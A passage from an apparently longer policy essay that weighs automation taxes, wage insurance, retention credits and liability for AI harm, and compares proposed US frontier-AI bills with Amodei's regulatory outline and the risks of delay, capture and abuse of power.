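| Layoffs caused by AI | Employers | They can give other reasons, and people they never hired do not appear |
| Robots and software | Companies that own them | Companies can rent AI instead, and officials must decide which machines count |
| Sales of AI services | AI companies | It also taxes AI that helps workers, and misses models that firms run themselves |
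| Profits that are high relative to payroll | Employers | It also hits companies that never needed many workers |

Since 2025, New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether AI or other automation was a reason. The state doesn't tax employers for answering yes, and doing so would give them more reason to answer no.

Politicians have proposed automation taxes more often than they have enacted them. The measure South Korea announced in 2017, often called the first robot tax, only cut a tax break for companies that invest in automation. The same year, the European Parliament rejected a call to consider taxing robots. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large US companies. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue from the use of their models. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he mentions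 taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains as ways to pay for income support if many people permanently lose work.

A 3% tax might or might not slow automation. Suppose a firm can replace workers who earn $400,000 a year with AI that costs $120,000, the same ratio as in the layoffs model. The tax is at most $3,600. If workers spend half their income in the industry that employs them, as the model's example assumes, the corrective tax is $120,000, far more than the 3% tax. If they spend only 2% there, the corrective tax is $4,800, and 3% is nearly enough. But the $4,800 covers only the industry's own lost sales, not the harm to other industries and to the workers.

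### The case against taxing productivity

In 2017, the economist Lawrence Summers objected to taxing robots, arguing that they create wealth and that nobody can explain why a government should tax them but not word processors or airline check-in kiosks. Suppose AI would save a firm $20 on a task and harm nobody. A $30 tax stops the firm from using it, so society loses $20 and the government collects nothing. More generally, *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, 1971) argues that, under certain conditions, a government that wants to help the poor should let firms produce as efficiently as they can and redistribute the income afterward.

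That argument is weaker when taxes already favor machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labor at 25.5% to 33.5% but equipment and software at about 5% after its 2017 tax reform. A firm can then save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. Cutting payroll taxes would correct some of this imbalance without requiring lawmakers to define a robot.

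Another of Diamond and Mirrlees's conditions is that the government can redistribute income well enough by other means. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, assume that it cannot fully do so and estimate that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7% of their value. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that robots should be taxed only while workers who cannot change occupation remain in the labor force. Both papers support a modest tax to help displaced workers, but neither supports one high enough to stop most automation.

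### Wage insurance and retention credits

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference in pay when they lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. In his June essay, Amodei recommends it, along with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He writes that governments should "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" because AI will probably make the economy productive enough to pay for them.

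The United States had a wage insurance program for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. If their new job paid less than the old one, the program paid them half of the difference for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The program appears to have paid for itself. Wage insurance might work less well against AI if people in many occupations lost their jobs at the same time, since someone who cannot find a job receives nothing.

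Wage insurance does not by itself slow automation. In the layoffs model, displaced workers recover 30% of their wages. Suppose the missing 70% is entirely due to lower pay in new jobs, and insurance funded by general taxes covers half of it. The seven firms then automate 67.5% of their tasks instead of 65%, because layoffs now reduce their sales by less. Workers suffer less, and the level of automation that would be best for the firms as a group rises from 35% to 52.5%.

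If each firm has to pay for the workers it displaces, the firms automate only 32.5%. US states already do something similar by charging employers more for unemployment insurance after they lay people off.

A retention credit pays employers to keep people. In the model, a credit of 0.30 for each task that a person still does reduces automation to 35% of tasks, as does a tax of 0.30 on each task that AI does. Averaged over all tasks, the tax raises 0.105 per task for the government, while the credit costs it 0.195. More than half of the spending on the credit goes to jobs that the firms would have kept anyway.

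Credits are also open to abuse. The US government paid employers to keep staff during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in September 2023 the tax authority stopped processing new claims because so many appeared improper. Firms would still much prefer a credit to a tax, which may explain why an AI company recommends one.

### Liability for harm

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Suppose a test costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The test prevents $20 million of expected harm, so a company that would have to pay for the accident has good reason to run it, whatever its rivals do. But a company with only $300 million cannot lose more than that, so the test reduces its expected loss by just $6 million, and it does better to skip the test. A government could require companies to carry insurance, although no insurer could cover a catastrophe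 that killed millions of people.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei supports the existing rule that companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Competitors may be liable even if they are all equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but an American appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting a sensible precaution.

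Liability law is much less useful against erosion. A worker who loses her job to AI usually has no legal claim against her employer, and nobody could say which accounting firm was responsible for a shortage of accountants ten years later.

### The bills before Congress

After the AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September, Senator Adam Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had to make independent monitors mandatory for all companies. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among the groups that asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government instead of the companies, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

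Congress was moving slowly, and none of the 11 bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

By December 4, members had put forward three proposals for frontier AI that would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares the proposals with the outline that Amodei published on November 30.

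| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could stop | Direct limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organizations | Dangerous models | None |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Any advanced model without approval for release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
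| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Dangerous training and releases | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

All four would bind every frontier developer in the United States, so no developer could gain by refusing, but some would set weaker minimum standards than others. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies could still compete by being less careful with all but the most dangerous models.

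Only the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's outline would limit pace directly. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing a model. While waiting, it might still use the model internally to build a better one, and its rivals would be under pressure to do the same. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well. It would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

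Amodei's waiting period is simpler. Every company would know in advance how long it had to wait and that its rivals had to wait too. The SAFE AI Act leaves more to the regulator, who could set a much stricter limit or none at all.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, though the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 has to start again in the next one.

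The White House has moved faster, and its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But a president can drop such a policy as quickly as he adopts it, so a company has less reason to trust that its rivals will still face the same rule next year.

None of these proposals would stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. A border charge would not help, because a dangerous model can do harm without being imported. Amodei would instead restrict China's access to chips, and Mowshowitz supports three bills for this purpose: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

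### Delay, capture and abuse of power

A rule that slows every company also delays the good their AI would do. Suppose AI will produce a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. A 90-day delay would then lead to about 25,000 deaths. If the delay also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people by one in 10,000, it saves 80,000 lives on average, which outweighs those deaths. A reduction of one in 100,000 would save only 8,000, which doesn't. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the next model, which nobody has measured.

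Governments could recover some of the lost time elsewhere. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. He proposes that regulators accept AI analysis in place of some of the slower experiments once the analysis proves reliable. Shortening the process by three months would make up for a 90-day delay in the AI that discovered the drug.

Established companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. The potters' memorial came from owners of large potteries, who made up about a seventh of the pottery owners in the district. Rules often cost large firms proportionally less. A $10 million audit would cost a startup with $50 million in annual revenue a fifth of that revenue, but it would cost Anthropic less than a thousandth of what it earned in the third quarter of 2026. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic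 CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. His proposal would exempt models that use less than a certain amount of computing power, which protects most startups but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

Incumbents can also ask for rules that are too weak. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. He also feared that passing it would block stronger regulation later. The draft is a reason to doubt Anthropic's motives, but not to reject the stricter bills, which Anthropic did not write. The Staffordshire potters also tried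 to change the bill they had asked for, and Parliament could still decide which of their arguments to accept.

A government with the power to block AI models could abuse it. In Judge Lin's view, the Trump administration had already punished Anthropic for criticizing it. An official who controlled the release of every new model could apply similar pressure without announcing any punishment, by approving one company's models more slowly than another's. The MONITOR Act would carry more of this risk than a law that lets companies release a model unless the government steps in and defends its decision in court.

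Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favoritism. Having independent organizations run the tests, as the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would, makes it harder for an official to invent a safety problem. But the testers have a reason to be lenient if the companies choose and pay them. A government could reduce both risks by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the testers at random.
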